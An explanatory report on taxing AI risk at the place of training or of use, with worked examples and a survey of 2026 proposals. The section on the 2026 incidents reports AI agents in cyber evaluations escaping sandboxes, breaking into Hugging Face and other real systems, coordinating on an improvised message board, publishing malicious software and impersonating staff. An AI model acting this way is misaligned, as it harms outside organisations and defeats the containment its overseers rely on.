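# Taxing AI risk where models are trained or where they are used

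## What does it mean to tax AI risk where a model is trained or where it is used?

A tax on AI risk is a charge that a government levies on companies that build or sell artificial intelligence, because their systems may harm people who neither make nor buy them. A developer can train a model in one place and sell access to it in many countries. A government acting alone can therefore charge developers for training models on its territory, wherever their customers are, or charge for the AI services its residents buy, wherever the models were trained. Economists call the first tax origin-based, because it follows the place of production, and the second destination-based, because it follows the customer.

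Researchers have studied the choice between taxing production and taxing use at length for value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that firms collect in instalments along the chain of production, and for taxes on carbon emissions. They have barely started to study it for AI. Much of the reasoning about AI therefore comes from VAT and carbon taxes, and it does not always carry over, because a finished model, unlike a ton of steel, can serve any number of customers.

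### External cost and corrective tax

Suppose a factory's chimney drops soot on the houses downwind. An extra ton of output earns the owner $50 in profit, but the soot from that ton costs the neighbours $70 in cleaning and doctors' bills. The owner makes the ton anyway because the neighbours pay the $70. Economists call the $70 an external cost, which is harm, or expected harm, that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price does not include.

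If the government charges $70 for the soot from each ton, the owner would lose $20 on the extra ton and stop making it, unless there is a cheaper way to deal with the soot. If a filter removes the soot for $30 a ton, the owner fits one and keeps $20. A rival who earns $100 a ton without a filter can pay the tax and keep producing. By this reckoning the rival should, because the ton brings in more than it costs everyone combined. A corrective tax is one set close to the external cost, so that whoever decides on the activity takes the harm into account. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who used industrial smoke as one of his examples in 1920.

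It matters what the government measures, because a tax on soot rewards the owner for fitting the filter, while a tax on tons of output does not, even though soot and output rise together. Tax lawyers call the measured quantity the tax base, and it is hard to choose one for AI because nobody can measure risk directly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible tax designs, points out that policymakers often tax a measurable stand-in for the harm, and that different stand-ins for the same harm can change behaviour in quite different ways.

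Faivre and Cen list harms that might count as external costs of AI, including higher electricity bills near data centres, cheaper cyberattacks and catastrophic risk, by which they mean events such as a loss of human control over AI systems or the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The expected external cost of a catastrophe is its probability times the damage it would cause, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of $900 billion in damage has an expected cost of $900 million. Both inputs are hard to estimate. Faivre and Cen call the probabilities for frontier AI inherently speculative, which is a serious weakness in a tax whose rate depends on them.

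Many proposals for AI taxes do not depend on such an estimate because they aim to raise revenue or share out the gains from automation. For these purposes, a government can pick a rate that brings in enough money and ignore the size of the external cost. The same tax can therefore be good at raising revenue but poor at correcting for that cost.

### Why a tax and not a rule

A government could forbid dangerous training runs or require safety measures before allowing them. The economic argument for a tax is that it requires officials to know less. They have to know both the harm a project may do and what it is worth to forbid the right projects, but they only have to estimate the harm to set a tax, although that is the hard part for AI. The developer, who knows the likely profits, then weighs them against the tax. Faivre and Cen add that tax offices already know how to assess, audit and collect,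 that a tax can be based on a measurable quantity without a technical standard for how to build a model, and that the revenue can pay for oversight. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other legislation can need a supermajority to get past a filibuster.

A government could also tax both training and use. Cap-and-trade, which *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) takes its title from, is an alternative to a tax. The government fixes the total quantity of an activity, issues permits for that quantity and lets firms trade them, so the market sets the price.

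The main objection in principle is that some harms should be forbidden rather than taxed. A company may treat the tax as a licence and carry on as before. Faivre and Cen think that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for any tax, because taxing them implies that some violation is acceptable if someone pays for it. They extend part of this worry to irreversible harms, including those of unsafe AI development, which no amount of tax revenue could repair.

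This objection is strong against using a tax in place of a ban when the harm deserves a ban. It is much weaker against taxing an activity that the law would otherwise permit free of charge, since the alternative to charging $900m is then charging nothing. A government can also do both, banning the runs it would not accept at any price and taxing the risk that remains in the others. Faivre and Cen likewise treat taxation as a complement to other rules.

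### From training to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes model development as starting with data, which developers and data workers collect and clean. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then process the data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal connections until it has a broad base of knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines this base model, for instance by rewarding good answers, with less computing and much more human labour. Engineers measure the calculation used to build a model, its training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an arithmetical step on a chip.

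The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, to make a usable system. Its own staff may be the first users. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of this internal use, the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, so internal use brings both benefits and risks before any customer has paid.

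A developer usually releases a model to the public either by selling access to it on computers the developer controls or by publishing its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, often fragments of words, and developers commonly bill customers by the token.

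Training and use overlap. Earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger training runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Developers also train smaller "student" models on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, so one model's inference produces training material for another. And they keep updating models after release. A law that taxes only training or only inference has to specify which of these activities count as training and which count as inference.

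A tax can attach at several points along the way. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue of options for American local, state and federal governments, has a good many that concern neither training nor use, such as levies on layoffs and on inherited wealth. The points that matter for a choice between training and use are these:

| Where the tax attaches | What the government measures | Which activity it covers |
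|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI processors that a company buys or imports | Training and inference alike |
| Data centres | Electricity or water used, or computing time sold | Training and inference alike |
| Training compute | FLOP that go into building a model | Training only |
| Tokens | Units of text that a model processes | Mostly inference for paying customers |
| Sales revenue | Income from AI services | Whatever the developer sells |

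Each of these taxes has gaps. Faivre and Cen observe that a token tax misses the upstream work of producing a model. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing also covers training, but a large company can avoid it by building its own data centre. A tax on a data centre's electricity closes that gap, but it falls on the data centre's operator, which may not be the company whose model creates the risk.

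Proposals to tax AI also differ in purpose. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define a token tax as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a developer that bills $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. They want the tax to protect public budgets and reduce inequality as AI replaces workers. They would exempt sales from one business to another, which suits a consumption tax much better than a tax on risk. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) covers proposals to tax computing, AI chips, robots and tokens, also with a focus on how income is distributed. Neither work provides evidence that a token tax or a chip tax makes AI safer.

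### Origin, destination and the border

An origin-based tax applies to a country's exports but not its imports, while a destination-based tax applies to imports but not exports. In *Destination-Based Cash Flow Taxation*, Devereux, Auerbach, Keen and colleagues (2021) give a numerical example for a general tax on business profit, not one meant to correct harm. A firm spends 100 on making goods in country A, then sells half of them there for 150 and the other half in country B for another 150, making a profit of 200. On a destination basis, A taxes the domestic sales minus the costs, which is 50, and B taxes the 150 of imports. On an origin basis, A taxes the whole 200 and B taxes nothing. Devereux and colleagues favour the destination basis largely because a company can move its factories or paper profits much more easily than its customers.

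A developer owes an origin-based AI tax in the country where it trains the model or where the computing takes place, and a destination-based tax in the customer's country. Chips, data centres and training compute suit an origin-based tax because they have a physical location. Tokens and revenue can be taxed on either basis, depending on whether the law uses the location of the computer that produced the answer or of the person who asked for it. Irwin and colleagues choose the person's location, so that countries without data centres of their own also receive revenue.

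The problem with taxing production in one country is leakage, the part of the taxed activity, or of its harm, that reappears abroad because of the tax. *Climate Change Policy in the International Context* (Weisbach and Kortum, 2023) illustrates the usual measure with carbon. If an American carbon tax cuts American emissions by 100 units but causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 20, leakage is 20% and global emissions fall by only 80 units. At 100% leakage, the tax would achieve nothing except moving factories to worse locations. Similarly, if a tax on AI training stops ten runs in the taxing country and three of them take place abroad instead, leakage is 30%. A single very large training run, though, moves entirely or not at all, whereas steel production can shift abroad gradually.

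Border adjustment is the standard answer to leakage. It combines an import charge on what untaxed foreign producers sell into the taxing country with an export rebate, which refunds the tax domestic producers have paid on what they sell abroad. In Weisbach and Kortum's example, if producing a piece of Korean steel released one ton of carbon dioxide, the United States would charge its own carbon tax rate on one ton when the steel arrived, and it would refund the carbon tax on American steel that was exported. With AI, a developer that trained abroad would pay a charge on its sales in the taxing country, and a developer that trained in the taxing country would recover the tax on the output it sold elsewhere.

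Suppose country A taxes training at a rate that works out to $10 for each unit of service the model later provides, and adjusts fully at the border. There are four possible cases.

| Place of training | Place of use | Tax on training | Adjustment at the border | Final tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $10 | none | $10 |
| A | Elsewhere | $10 | rebate of $10 | $0 |
| Elsewhere | A | $0 | import charge of $10 | $10 |
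| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | $0 | none | $0 |

In the last column, the tax no longer depends on where a model is trained. Every unit of service that residents of A use bears $10, and every other unit bears nothing. An origin-based tax with full border adjustment is therefore a destination-based tax, whatever the statute calls it. Weisbach and Kortum show that a carbon tax on production likewise becomes a tax on domestic consumption when it has border adjustments on goods. If A keeps the import charge but drops the export rebate, the second row stays at $10, and the tax falls on everything trained in A as well as everything used there. The European Union's carbon border mechanism, as proposed, had an import charge and no export rebate.

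The comparison between carbon and AI is not quite exact. Each ton of steel has its own emissions, so an accountant can in principle calculate how much carbon tax went into it. A training run happens once for customers in all countries, and no part of it belongs specifically to exports. The $10 per unit in the table therefore depends on an accounting convention, which a legislature would have to choose. The simplest is probably to divide the training tax in proportion to sales.

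### A numerical example

We can compare the taxes using a hypothetical developer in country A that plans a training run costing $1,000m. The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates for a real model. The cost is large but not absurd, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

| Item | $ million |
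|---|---|
| Cost of the training run | 1,000 |
| Worldwide sales, net of running costs | 1,800 |
| – of which in A (30%) | 540 |
| – of which elsewhere (70%) | 1,260 |
| Profit before tax | 800 |
| Expected external cost of the run | 900 |
| Extra cost of moving the run out of A | 100 |

Left to itself, the developer goes ahead because its $1,800m of income exceeds its $1,000m of cost. With the $900m of expected harm to other people included, the project has a net loss of $100m, so on these figures it should not go ahead.

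That verdict leaves out customers' gains, since customers usually value a service at more than they pay for it. If those gains exceeded $100m, the run would be worth having. The example sets them at zero for simplicity. It also makes the contestable assumption that the whole external cost comes from the run itself and does not depend on how much the model is used. Moving the run abroad costs the developer $100m, for example through delay and more expensive computing, but doesn't change sales or the expected $900m of harm to other people.

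## Which AI taxes have been proposed or enacted, and where does each one fall?

Few of the AI taxes politicians have proposed would stop the hypothetical developer's run, and few are meant to. Most of the proposals are American, and their sponsors mostly want to raise money for people who lose their jobs or for places that host data centres.

The first four taxes in the table depend on where the data centre is, the next five on where the sale takes place, and the last on the company's ownership.

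| Proposal | Taxed quantity and rate | Payer | Imports and exports | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Senate committee | Diesel generators, in tiers tied to capacity | Data centres | Exports bear it, imports do not | State budget | Budget proposal, June 2026 |
| Senator Warren | Data centres' energy use, no rate reported | AI companies | No rule reported | Health care, jobs, education | Op-ed, May 2026 |
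| Representative Salinas | Data centres' electricity, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres over 1 megawatt | Exports bear it, imports do not | Land, housing, infrastructure | House bill, August 2026 |
| Senator Wyden | Data-centre revenue, "low single-digit" percentage | Data-centre operators | Exports bear it, foreign data centres undecided | Affected workers and communities | White paper, August 2026 |
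| Mark Cuban | Tokens, under 50 cents per million | Commercial AI providers | No rule reported | Federal revenue | Public suggestion, May 2026 |
| Tom Steyer | Tokens, "a fraction of a cent" each | Large AI companies | No rule reported | Sovereign wealth fund | Campaign proposal |
| Representative Casar | The higher of 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue, to start | Large AI companies | No rule in the sponsor's announcement | Public jobs | In House committees since August 2026 |
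| Dario Amodei | Revenue from model use, 3% | AI companies | No rule reported | Redistribution | Public suggestion |
| Irwin, Wu and Barez | Tokens sold to consumers | Sellers | Imports bear it, exports do not | Public budgets, inequality | Academic proposal |
| Senator Sanders | Half of the company's shares | Companies with over $200m of AI receipts | Depends on the company, not the customer | Payments and services for the public | In a Senate committee since June 2026 |

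### Taxes that follow the data centre

Virginia's proposal has the least to do with AI. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) describes a budget plan under which data centres would pay a fee on their diesel generators but keep a sales tax exemption that was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025. Diesel exhaust is a standard example of an external cost, so the fee makes some sense as a charge for air pollution, but a data centre would owe the same amount whether its computers were training a frontier model or storing photos.

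Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has proposed an excise tax on AI's energy use, alongside a wealth tax and changes to the corporate minimum tax, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has a similar idea. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Salinas expects a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. At that rate, a training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 million kilowatt-hours and owe $2.4 million, a very small share of the total for a run costing hundreds of millions.

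Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has the most detailed plan. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax the gross receipts (revenue before costs) of anyone who operates a data centre in the United States. For all but the largest companies, the tax would shrink in proportion to the share of a data centre's assets that predate 2024.

A tax on receipts would miss a developer that trains a model in its own data centre, because it doesn't bill itself. To cover this case, the staff would calculate minimum receipts as the data centre's costs plus a profit margin, and tax that amount whenever actual receipts are lower. The rule would apply to operators above a size threshold, for which the staff suggest $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to data centres that work mainly for one very large customer. It would bring in-house training into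 the tax base, although it isn't specific to training.

Suppose the hypothetical developer falls under this rule, the rate is 3%, and the minimum figure equals the $1,000m cost of the run. The tax is then $30m, a thirtieth of the $900m in expected harm to other people. The developer's profit drops from $800m to $770m, so the run still goes ahead.

Wyden's tax is origin-based. An American data centre would owe it even on computing sold to foreigners, and the white paper offers no refund for those sales. The staff leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, but suggest that America's lead in infrastructure and non-tax barriers may limit avoidance. Data centres in space, however, would owe the tax on services to American customers, and if an operator claimed to be foreign, the government would withhold the tax from the customers' payments. This is an import charge,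 and in principle the same rule could apply to a data centre in Canada.

The staff invited comments until the end of August and planned to release draft legislative text in the autumn.

### Taxes that follow the sale

The proposed token taxes could differ greatly in size. Digital Today reported in May that the investor Mark Cuban wanted a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, with exemptions for open-source models and for models run on users' own devices. Tom Steyer proposed a tax of a "fraction of a cent" while running for governor of California, but Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* notes that he did not specify the fraction. If the unit is a token, a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, which is 200 times Cuban's ceiling.

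A fixed charge per token also falls most heavily on cheap models. At Cuban's ceiling, a service that sells a million tokens for $10 would pay 5% of its price, while one that sells them for $1 would pay 50%. If the most capable models are both the most expensive and the most dangerous, a tax meant to reduce risk should fall most heavily on expensive models.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act avoids this problem by using percentages. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, whichever yields more, while unemployment is 5% or less. Both rates rise with unemployment. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the tax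 would exclude some research and nonprofit uses, and the bill would measure unemployment by U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work.

In an interview reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said the tax is calculated two ways because he expects companies to redefine the token if the government taxes only tokens. At the starting rates, though, the token calculation would seldom matter for a company that sells all its tokens at market prices. A developer with $600m of AI revenue would owe $18m under the revenue calculation, and its tokens would have to be worth more than $900m for the token calculation to exceed that. This could happen if it gives away a lot of service or uses its own models heavily, provided the law counts those tokens. PolicyRisk describes the base as tokens processed, which would include them. *Casar Leads Introduction of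 New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes it as the tokens that companies sell, which would exclude them.

For models with published weights, the company that deploys the model would pay the tax, and only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. The House referred the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means, according to the bill's congressional record.

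A tax on sales could go by the seller's location or the customer's, so attaching to sales doesn't by itself make any of these taxes destination-based. Neither Casar's announcement nor PolicyRisk's summary contains a rule on foreign sellers or on sales to foreign customers. If the hypothetical developer is American and its sales figures stand in for revenue, it would owe $54m at the 3% rate on its worldwide sales of $1,800m, but $16.2m on its domestic sales of $540m. Of the token taxes here, only the one from Irwin, Wu and Barez clearly settles whose location counts, and it uses the customer's.

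The other proposals to tax sales are less detailed. According to Osmonbekov, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use and conceded that this was against his economic interest. Bill Gates has backed taxes on tokens and robots. Roll Call reports that Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants a token tax on commercial uses to fund apprenticeships.

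### A tax on owning the company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would collect his tax in shares. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would have to issue enough new shares to the Treasury to give the government half of the company's equity, so a firm with 100 million shares outstanding would issue another 100 million. It would also owe tax on shares it issued later.

This bill uses training compute only to define "AI services," which a company provides if it develops, distributes or sells a model trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company owes half of its equity whether it trains one such model or ten, so the tax gives it no reason to skip the next training run. The bill could still influence safety, since a public commission would vote the shares and public safety is one of its stated goals.

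A tax on ownership gives a company a reason to change its nationality. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* cites a summary that mentions rules against moving offshore. The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

### What opponents say about location

Opponents of these taxes often argue that AI will go elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that a tax on computing would redirect investment without slowing AI worldwide, and that Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates stand ready to receive the data centres. ITIF applies this argument both to taxes on data-centre operators and to taxes on people who buy AI services, but it is much stronger against taxes on operators, because American customers mostly stay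 in America. ITIF's example of companies looking abroad also involves political resistance to building data centres at home, which is a different deterrent from a tax.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has attacked Wyden's plan. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax* (Michel, 2026) models a data centre with $220m of revenue and a 15% profit margin, or $33m. A 3% tax on revenue takes $6.6m, which is 20% of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes already take 80% of profit in this model, nothing would be left. Michel warns that the tax could end new data-centre development and make the United States lose its lead, but he doesn't estimate how much building would move abroad. The operator in his model has thin margins and ordinary customers, so its position is very different from that of a developer that expects $800m from a $1,000m training run.

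In Leddy's round-up, three Tax Foundation analysts object that Wyden's plan to end tax breaks for data centres leaves out foreign investment and so may push data centres overseas. Michel's colleague Scott Lincicome, also in the round-up, worries that data centres will move overseas if governments block them, but he predicts that companies would build them without subsidies.

### Why so few of them target catastrophe

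Ramzanali's October 2026 summary gives a rough idea of what these taxes are for. He writes that they can raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, make data centres bear local costs, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check power. He does not list catastrophic risk. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, do find lawmakers worried about society and global security as well as jobs and the environment. But they complain that people are debating which tax to use before anyone has settled the aim or asked what a tax can do about it.

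Casar's bill comes closest to a corrective tax, since he wants it to slow automation as well as pay for jobs. But the tax rate depends on unemployment, so it would not change if a new model made it much easier to build a biological weapon while unemployment stayed at 4%.

Proposals to tax large training runs for safety reasons come from outside government. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz has proposed one such tax, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed another, called "data taxation".

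### Final services or computing equipment

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who published a public-finance framework for AI with the Brookings Institution in January 2026, would rather tax final AI services than computing equipment. Ramzanali cites their figure that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. A government that expects AI to replace workers therefore needs another source of revenue.

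The usual argument for taxing the final service is that a tax on equipment distorts how firms produce things. Suppose a hospital can have its scheduling done by clerks for $100 or by AI for $95. A 10% tax on computing, passed on in full, raises the price of the AI to $104.50. The hospital hires the clerks, the scheduling uses up $5 more than it had to, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the patient's final bill raises money without affecting the hospital's choice. (Casar would presumably count the clerks' jobs as a success.)

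A tax on equipment works best when many countries adopt it together, because firms can build their next data centre abroad. A government needs less cooperation from other countries to tax what its own residents buy.

This reasoning assumes that a firm's choice of equipment doesn't harm anyone else. The hypothetical developer's training run does harm others, so a charge on it corrects a distortion. Irwin, Wu and Barez's plan exempts business customers, which doesn't fit that purpose either, since a model that can help with a cyberattack is no safer when a company buys it.

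Reducing risk and raising revenue also call for different measures of success. A $900m tax on the hypothetical run exceeds the $800m profit, so the developer cancels the run and the government collects nothing. On the example's figures, that is the right result for reducing risk, but a jobs fund would get no money from the tax. Training abroad also affects the two aims differently. If the developer trains abroad and still sells to American customers, a tax on those sales raises the same revenue as before. But if the danger is a loss of control over the model, moving the run abroad makes Americans no safer.

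## Does the harm arise in training or in use?

A corrective tax works best when it falls on the act that causes the harm. For a factory, that means taxing the soot it emits rather than the goods it produces. With AI, the harmful act could be training a model, testing it, using it inside the company or selling it to the wrong customer, and these may happen in different countries.

Faivre and Cen think that when harm grows with the number of people who use a service, a consumption tax, collected when the customer buys, may work better than a tax further up the chain. When harm comes from development, such as from the mere fact that someone is training a large model, they would tax development. A tax near the customer makes most sense if customers respond to price and can switch to something less harmful. If the harm is hard to undo, as when anyone can get hold of a frontier model without guardrails,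 a tax near the developer makes more sense.

Their rule concerns the stage at which harm arises, which is not quite the same as the country where it arises. They give electricity as an example of a harm that grows with use. But if a customer in France uses a model that runs in Virginia, Virginians pay the higher electricity bills. A French tax on the service would discourage that use, and the French treasury would keep the money.

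### Where each risk arises

| Risk | What it grows with | Where the harm lands |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and unauthorised actions in training, testing and internal use | Poorly contained runs, whether or not anyone buys the model | Wherever the affected people or systems are |
| Theft of a model | Neither training nor sales directly, mostly weak security | Wherever the thief uses it |
| Misuse by customers | Access to the model | Wherever the victims are |
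| Pressure on rivals to hurry | Advances at the frontier, more than total training or sales | Worldwide |

The harm stays in the country of use in none of these rows, except by coincidence.

A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so a model that the developer has never released is as much of a target as one with a million customers. A training tax makes it more expensive to create a model worth stealing, but it doesn't reward the developer for securing it. A sales tax has even less to do with theft, since the thief won't pay it.

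Misuse is the strongest argument for taxing use. Faivre and Cen describe how frontier models have made cyberattacks cheaper and easier for people with little skill, while the victims pay for the losses and for better security afterwards. But this harm grows with access, not with the amount of text customers buy. A criminal could do more damage with $50 of tokens than a bank does with $5 million, yet a percentage tax would charge the bank 100,000 times as much. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, people gain access without any sale to tax.

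Pressure on rivals is harder to assign to either training or use. If one developer pulls ahead, others may cut their testing short to catch up. The first model at a new level of capability probably adds much more of this pressure than the tenth, even if all ten took the same amount of computing to train. By contrast, the tenth ton of carbon dioxide does about as much damage as the first.

### The incidents of 2026

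In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

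A research model that OpenAI had trained only for internal use did most of this. Many copies of it ran as agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) and cooperated through a message board they had improvised. An agent posted the first message on 12 May, during a training run, two months before the break-in.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose model had attacked it. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and report the attack to law enforcement.

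Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. The models' prompts told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor meant that they did. In the most serious case, the models got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case in September.

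The contractor was Irregular, an Israeli security company. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, and that Irregular's chief executive blames a configuration mistake.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble. In late July, it found 19 actions beyond the scope of its tests in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), reports that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October, agents in an outside firm's test probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff but did not reach private data.

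### What could a sales tax have charged for?

OpenAI didn't sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a sales tax would have collected nothing on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also copied some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI would have owed tax on that model's sales, but the amount would have been the same if the tests had gone perfectly, so sealing the test environment properly would not have lowered its bill.

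Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran a model with published weights on its own machines. If the commercial models had processed the data, a token tax would have charged Hugging Face, the victim, for the investigation and charged the attacker nothing.

A training tax would have done somewhat better, because it would have applied to the research model whether or not OpenAI sold it, and a high enough rate might have stopped OpenAI from building it. But a tax on FLOP doesn't depend on how a model behaves, and the harm in these cases doesn't seem to rise steadily with computing. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part, so the tax on each would have been similar. In Anthropic's three incidents,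 the newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest recognised real systems and carried on. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. At AISI, a single agent was responsible for most of the 19 actions.

A tax on training compute would also miss tests of finished models, which are inference, unless the law counted them as part of development. A tax on all computing in a data centre would cover the tests but make them more expensive, and testing is how developers find out that a model is dangerous. Faivre and Cen say that a corrective tax should fall on something the taxpayer can still reduce. Badly contained runs needed reducing here, but no AI tax now before a legislature is based on them. Faivre and Cen also point out that taxing every kind of training could discourage smaller companies from adapting a model to their own purposes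 when that would be useful.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions a design that comes closer, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest after a set period if the model has caused no safety issues. Under this design, OpenAI would have lost its deposit on the research model even though it hadn't sold anything. The weakness is that safety issues can go undetected. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found out only because it went looking, and a developer that stood to lose a large deposit would have good reason not to.

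The damage in these incidents was tiny next to the $900m of expected harm in the hypothetical example. They show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone has bought it, but not how large that harm is compared with misuse by customers. Where victims can be identified, as most could be here, making the developer compensate them would fit the harm better than either tax.

### Models that nobody buys

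Companies also use models internally for ordinary work, such as writing code or helping to train the next model. A token tax misses this use unless the law treats the company as its own customer and assigns a price to the use, much as Senator Wyden's staff would do for data centres that serve their owners. Even then, the customer is the developer itself, so a destination-based tax on internal use would go to the developer's home country, which would probably also collect an origin-based tax. A country that only buys AI services could not tax a foreign developer's internal use.

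Faivre and Cen add that a tax on tokens or on access through an API, which lets other companies' software call a model, could push firms to shift development towards computing that bypasses both. Zvi Mowshowitz made a stronger version of the argument in the GPT-4 era, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*. He wrote that calling a finished model costs very little and adds little risk, whereas training it is expensive and carries the most danger. A fixed charge per call would also encourage developers to build the most powerful model they can, so that each call is worth the tax. He proposed a tax on training runs that would rise faster than their size.

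Mowshowitz was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who wanted a small charge on calls to discourage people from leaving models running unsupervised in loops. The Hugging Face incident makes Slesinsky's worry look better founded than it did at the time, because OpenAI found that agents using an enormous amount of reasoning effort drove most of the attack. The harm came from running the model for a long time, not only from having trained it. But the agents ran inside OpenAI, and Mowshowitz had listed internal use as the first difficulty in enforcing Slesinsky's charge.

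### The case for taxing sales

Developers pay for training because they expect to sell the result. A tax on sales lowers the return on the next training run, although a tax in one country lowers it at most in proportion to that country's share of the market. Customers get access at the point of sale, so it is also a sensible place to deal with misuse.

The price probably won't put off many attackers, since they gain so much for so little money. A levy graded by the model's assessed risk might work better, because it gives the developer a reason to add safeguards. Suppose country A charges 10% on sales of models that fail a safety assessment and 2% on sales of those that pass. The hypothetical developer, with $540m of domestic sales, would owe $54m if its model failed and $10.8m if it passed, so it would be worth spending up to $43.2m to pass. Faivre and Cen discuss such reduced rates, and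 warn that a firm may learn to pass the test without reducing the underlying risk much.

A sales levy is also better timed. Nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained, which is why, as Anthropic explains, developers test models before releasing them. A training tax has to rely on something known in advance, such as planned FLOP, and Faivre and Cen expect developers to restructure their models around any size threshold. By the first sale, the government can have test results, and it can raise the rate later if researchers discover a new danger.

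But the version customers get may be much safer than the version in the laboratory. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. An assessor could correctly give such a model the lowest rate, and the levy would include no charge for what the unguarded version did during testing.

### Use in one country, harm in another

If a resident of country A uses a model to attack a hospital in country B, A collects the revenue from a destination-based tax and B suffers the harm. If the attacker lives in B, A collects nothing from that use, even if the hospital is in A.

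The 2026 incidents also crossed borders. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) reports that agents in training or evaluation accessed the service that reports Australia's Medicare statistics, which could happen without any Australian buying anything. In another post, Willison (2026) relays reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department and that OpenAI's agents made unauthorised edits to Wikimedia sites. A model can be trained in one country, tested by a contractor from a second and sold in a third, and harm somebody in a fourth.

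An origin-based tax doesn't follow the harm either, because it applies where the run takes place. This matters less for the developer's behaviour, which depends on the size of the bill and not on which government sends it, than for how much governments will want to charge. If the $900m of expected harm falls evenly on everyone in the world and A has 5% of the world's people, A's residents bear $45m of it. A government that cared only about them would set the training tax at $45m. That would cut the developer's profit from $800m to $755m, and the run would still go ahead.

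### One risk, many sales

An accountant can divide carbon emissions among tons of steel because each ton adds more. Part of AI's footprint works the same way, since each prompt uses electricity. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that training a leading model takes close to 10^27 FLOP, and that a company with OpenAI's traffic of 2.5 billion prompts a day uses roughly as much every year to answer them. But the risk of the training run does not grow with the number of prompts, because the developer incurs it once.

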